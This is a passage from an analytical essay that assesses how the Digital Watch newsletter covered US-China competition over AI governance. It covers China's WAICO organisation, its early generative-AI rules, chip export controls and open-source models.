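The treaty also departs from the 2023 initiative in two ways that readers can see only if they know the initiative's full text. The initiative, as published by China's Ministry of Commerce in 2023, called for discussions on an institution "within the United Nations framework" and welcomed companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals as partners in governing AI. China then built an organisation outside the UN, and its nine-page treaty gives non-state representatives no role, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment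 July to August 2026* (2026), a review on the blog of DENIC, Germany's domain registry. The "five aspects" omit the UN institution, so readers who relied on them could not have noticed the first change.

### What WAICO's membership can test

Eight more countries signed soon after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37 members. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Chinese-language news item from Qianlong. SESEC counts 16 of the 37 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The latest available count, from DENIC, is 38 members by the end of August. DENIC does not name the newest member and notes that no Western state has joined.

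According to SESEC, a Chinese centre for scientific exchange estimated that the 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Much of the population share comes from China itself, which has about 1.4 billion people, so the number of governments that have signed is a better measure of China's success in persuading others.

Thirty-eight is about a quarter of 155, but this doesn't measure how far off Digital Watch's expectation was, because that expectation was about the 2023 initiative. WAICO is a separate body that China proposed 21 months later, and it is open to any state, whether or not it takes part in Belt and Road. Signing a treaty also commits a government to more than endorsing a list of principles does. A country might agree with all eleven suggestions and still stay out of WAICO because it prefers to work through the UN or wants to see what the organisation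 does first.

The accuracy of the forecast also depends on what "bring together" means. If attending a meeting counts, the 2026 conference came closer to the forecast. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended. That figure combines countries with organisations, and the representatives did not join anything by attending.

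WAICO is still relevant evidence, because SESEC traces its principles to the 2023 initiative and it is a forum that governments have actually joined. It had 38 members at the end of August 2026, so at least 117 of the 155 Belt and Road countries had not joined. Taking part in Belt and Road did not lead most governments straight into a Chinese AI organisation, although the newsletter's reasoning implied it would. Testing the forecast directly would require a list of the governments that have endorsed the 2023 initiative itself, which neither the weekly nor the monthly provided.

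## The idea of a contest over AI governance

Digital Watch often presents the United States and China as rivals in AI. Its coverage describes three separate contests, over who builds the best AI systems, who controls the chips that train and run them, and whose rules other governments adopt. A country can win one of these and lose another. For example, export controls may slow a Chinese laboratory without persuading any government to copy American AI policy, and a government could copy Chinese law while its officials kept using ChatGPT.

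The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* separates competition over capabilities and adoption from competition over which "modes of governance" spread with AI systems. Digital Watch combines the two in its headline for issue 223 of DW Weekly, which puts an American plan, a Chinese proposal for an international organisation and European regulation under the phrase "AI race heats".

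### Did regulating first give China an advantage?

In issue 133 (October 2023), Digital Watch argued that China had given itself a "significant advantage" in the race to influence global standards. It reasoned that China had regulated generative AI first, that early rules bring influence, that China's approach sat between weak American regulation and strict European regulation, and that the Belt and Road Initiative gave it a very large audience.

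China was the first country to regulate generative AI, if only binding national rules written for it count. Italy had already investigated ChatGPT, as Digital Watch noted in July, but under older law. Digital Watch added that "very few acknowledge" China's lead. Yet *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a prominent US think tank, had described Beijing that July as leading the way in AI regulation.

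The inference from being first to being influential is weaker. Digital Watch's evidence was that some US experts wanted to engage with China "to learn from its experience", but people can learn from a law without copying it. Its September 2023 monthly is more helpful on how rules spread, with an article on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU law to shape practice elsewhere. Digital Watch (2023) explained that the EU's Digital Services Act binds any company with European users, and that 15 of the 19 large platforms and search engines under its strictest rules were American. It also reported that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had strongly influenced China's own. The GDPR was far from the first privacy law, and itself replaced a 1995 EU directive, so its influence came more from the size of the European market than from its timing.

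Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a better case for Chinese influence in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article on the security site War on the Rocks. They also write of a "potential first-mover advantage", but base it on China's activity in international standards bodies and America's absence from them. China says it filed 505 proposals with the two main bodies in 2025. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect technical skill or just volume.

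Chinese rules can also spread through the models themselves. Under a Chinese security standard, developers must sample 4,000 items from a body of training data and reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, according to Wong and Fedasiuk, and the political slant persists in downloaded copies even after researchers remove the basic filters. A Kenyan company that builds on such a model imports some Chinese content policy, regardless of Kenyan law. This influence is real, but it comes from offering good models for free, and China could have gained it without regulating first.

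Placing China "in between" the United States and the EU makes sense only if strictness is measured on a single scale. Digital Watch cites the loosened final text of the Interim Measures and the quick approvals that followed. This evidence shows that China softened its own position, but not where it stood relative to Europe. China is far stricter than the EU on political content, and a government that wants to control what chatbots say about it may like the Chinese rules for that reason. Europe's position has also changed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months in 2026.

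China has many Belt and Road partners, but not many joined WAICO when China founded it. The ties could still influence countries' AI rules more slowly. Wong and Fedasiuk put Chinese investments and contracts in digital infrastructure abroad at more than $22 billion since 2017, or roughly $200 million for each of 106 countries. They argue that a ministry with Huawei equipment and Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese-style rules for convenience. Their examples are joint AI standards announced with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for Southeast Asia. They do not name a country that has copied the Interim Measures. In 2023, China had a chance to influence other countries' AI rules, but Digital Watch wrote as if it had already done so.

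### Why China moved so quickly

In issue 120, Digital Watch asked why a country with few of the leading AI companies regulated so fast. It gave two explanations and said both might be true.

One was market power. China's market is too large to ignore, so American companies that want customers there must follow its rules. This explains why the rules might matter to Americans better than it explains their timing. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. Google had left the mainland search market in 2010, and a plan to return collapsed after its employees revolted, as Wong and Fedasiuk recount. With so few American companies trying to enter, the Chinese government had little need to hurry because of them.

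The other explanation was that China wanted to act before its own companies set terms that it would later have to undo. This fits better, since the first companies Digital Watch reported as winning approval were Chinese. But Digital Watch then said that China's position was "uncannily similar" to the EU's, because both faced the growing influence of American companies. That comparison is about market power and doesn't support this explanation, since restraining a Chinese company like Baidu has little to do with American influence.

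Digital Watch left out political control, which is surprising given the ban on content contrary to "core socialist values". According to Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese policy has treated model safety first as a matter of regime security. A chatbot that might discuss Taiwan freely with millions of people would give officials a reason to act quickly. They could also build on existing rules on labelling and filing algorithms, to which the Interim Measures refer providers.

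### The forecast of July 2023

On 24 July 2023, Digital Watch wrote in issue 121 that coming US executive action might focus on "tackling China's growth in the AI race", but that a focus on safety, security and trust was more likely. On 9 August, President Biden signed an order to ban or restrict some American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI.

How far this counts against the forecast depends on what the forecast covered. Digital Watch was discussing the action that the White House had promised on responsible innovation. The order that followed in October dealt mainly with safety and the use of AI at home, so if the forecast covered only that action, Digital Watch was right. But it wrote loosely of "the executive order(s)", and a reader who took this to mean all executive action on AI would have been surprised about two weeks after the forecast. Even on that broader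 reading, a single event can't refute a claim that something is "less likely". The forecast's main weakness was treating safety and China as alternatives, when the administration could and did pursue both through separate orders.

In its September monthly, Digital Watch listed the investment limits under geopolitics, separately from the news on AI governance. The French edition describes the US government as restricting "ses investissements" (its own investments), but the order applied to private investors.

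### From "tit-for-tat" to the H200

When the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, issue 133 of Digital Watch called the move the "latest tit-for-tat". The phrase suggests a response to China, but the same sentence explains that the new controls would close loopholes in the 2022 US measures. Digital Watch could have pointed to China's controls on exports of chipmaking metals, which issue 119 had mentioned in July, but issue 133 doesn't bring them up.

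Digital Watch also wrote that China "will be unable to obtain" high-end chips for training powerful models. This wrongly assumed that a ban would keep China from getting them. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) lists chip smuggling and the use of computers abroad among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories stayed close behind American ones. Digital Watch itself reported in January 2026 that analysts had observed Chinese firms using intermediaries to get restricted technology.

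By then, US policy had partly changed direction. The Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. Digital Watch reported the administration's argument that this balanced economic and security interests, and critics' warning that it could strengthen China's military and surveillance. In a separate item, it reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The item doesn't mention that Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, which would find it harder to keep up without the chips.

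Readers also can't tell whether the two items describe the same charge. One reports a 25 per cent fee, while the other mentions plans for a 25 per cent tariff on AI chip exports, though tariffs are normally taxes on imports.

A larger problem is that the items treat the outcome as mostly up to Washington. Digital Watch reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, and asked whether the policy would limit China's ambitions or speed up its access to computing power. But according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing restricted imports after the US relaxed its controls, to protect its own chip industry. Chan told the committee that domestic chips made up nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese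 chipmaking over the longer term. "Tit-for-tat" describes this poorly, because China's most important response was to build up its own chip industry.

### An "escalating" competition over rules

In issue 223, Digital Watch described the AI Action Plan and wrote that China had "responded" with a global plan and a proposed organisation. The newsletter said it was therefore "not hard to conclude" that the United States and China were in an "escalating AI governance competition" and held "distinctly different visions".

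China probably did not write its plan in response to the American one. It published the plan at an annual conference three days after the American plan came out, and officials could hardly have drafted and cleared it in that time. China may still have been responding to US policy more generally. Just Security, a US site on security law and policy, sees China's claim to champion multilateralism as taking shape in opposition to American export controls and talk of dominance.

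"Escalating" also requires a comparison over time, which the newsletter didn't make. Later events make the word seem more justified than it did in 2025. In June 2026, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI, and a month later 29 countries founded WAICO. The statement came out of a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative, then with 24 signatories, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a Brookings policy dialogue feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together deepen a two-sided view of AI governance. But Pax Silica is better evidence of a contest over supply chains than of one over rules.

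The claim that the US and China have different visions is the weakest. Just Security found growing convergence between their July 2025 plans in three core areas of AI policy. The two governments could still compete, and similar aims may make them compete harder if they want the same customers.

Analysts also disagree about how well China is doing. Speakers in the Brookings dialogue called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, though 13 of the 37 members were African by the end of July. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the US on global governance. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before believing in it. Wong and Fedasiuk are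 more worried, though a strong Chinese threat also helps their argument that the United States should return to international bodies.

### Open source and the "asymmetric" race

Diplo's Jovan Kurbalija examined the rivalry through open-source AI in a 2025 essay, *The open-source gambit*. American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed and charge for access, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run or adapt it. According to Digital Watch's *The US push for AI dominance through openness*, Kurbalija argued that the AI Action Plan made such models a means of influence. If developers elsewhere build on American models, their products will depend on American technology and, the plan's backers hope, reflect American values. Kurbalija also warned that the promise of openness might clash with the plan's nationalism.

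Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also found the plan's insistence on open models more surprising than its deregulation. Kurbalija was right about how openness can create influence, but a year later China was making better use of it. As Chan told Congress, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. American laboratories had less commercial reason to release strong open models, and a White House recommendation could not change that by itself. On 24 July 2026, a year and a day after the plan, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Meta published a letter calling for a radical shift towards open-weight AI, according to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade.

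China's lead in open models may not last. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer describes speculation that Chinese companies will stop releasing their models openly as training costs and safety risks grow. However, Xi restated China's commitment to open source in July 2026.

In early 2026, a Digital Watch item questioned the idea of a race with one winner, which it attributed to the "new" AI Action Plan, then about six months old. It cited unnamed analysts who expected "asymmetric competition", in which the United States might dominate advanced AI services while China led in large-scale industrial use. This account was an improvement on "AI race heats". The race story has also been promoted by companies with a stake in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won lucrative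 defence contracts.

Brookings supports much of the item's analysis. It describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as robots and cars. But it also stresses that developers abroad, including in Silicon Valley, widely use Chinese models, so the division between American services and Chinese factories is less clear than Digital Watch suggested. The gap between the best American and Chinese models also seems to be narrowing. In April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind. By July, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, described them in DigiChina's forum as approaching the frontier.

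The "asymmetric" item is about who builds and uses AI, and it doesn't show whose rules other countries will adopt. A reader could accept all of it and still expect either the US or Chinese government to have more influence over regulation.

### Did Digital Watch judge both governments by the same standard?

In 2023 it did not always do so. In issue 121, Digital Watch was sceptical of the American companies' voluntary commitments and expected them to have little effect abroad, because intergovernmental processes are slow. Three months later, issue 133 said that China's Global AI Governance Initiative would "undoubtedly influence other processes", although the same author wrote both articles and international bodies had not become any faster. The second article ended by quoting the Global Times on why the West could not squeeze China out, without telling readers that the Chinese Communist Party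 controls the newspaper.

Other passages are harder on China or kinder to Washington. Digital Watch asked whose business secrets the Interim Measures would protect, and issue 133 called China's approach "deeply ideological". Issue 223 called the American plan "bold" and mentioned its aim to "democratise AI innovation", but described China's proposal in one plain sentence. The October 2023 item on chips was fair to both sides. It quoted China's complaint of "unilateral bullying", the US commerce secretary's explanation that the controls targeted military uses of AI, and an American industry group's doubts.

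The short items from early 2026 contain more criticism of American policy than of Chinese policy. Digital Watch reported several objections to the H200 decision, but its item on Chinese robots and quantum technology moving into everyday use cites no critics. Its report on Xi's New Year address does mention that some European governments had restricted Chinese models over data security. Some of the difference is probably because critics of American policy are easier to quote. Prominent ones speak at Davos, while few people in China criticise Xi on the record. But the item on companion chatbots cited Chinese legal experts on enforcement problems, so writers can sometimes find critical comment from within China.

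Digital Watch's treatment of open source is harder to explain this way. It described American openness as a "strategic weapon", but *Open-source tech shapes the future of global AI governance*, its report on an interview Kurbalija gave to the Global Times, places China's embrace of open-source AI in a tradition of cooperation going back to the early internet. Kurbalija also called China's slogan of a "community of shared future in cyberspace" more relevant than ever. He heads the organisation that runs Digital Watch, so the site was reporting its own director's opinion as news. Schaefer, by contrast, sees Chinese open models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and Kurbalija had said much the same about the American plan. A later essay by Kurbalija comes closer to applying a single standard to both countries. *The strategic shift toward open-source AI*, Digital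 Watch's summary of that essay, says that the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model and the American endorsement of open source together marked a turning point, and that openness had become a geostrategic necessity.
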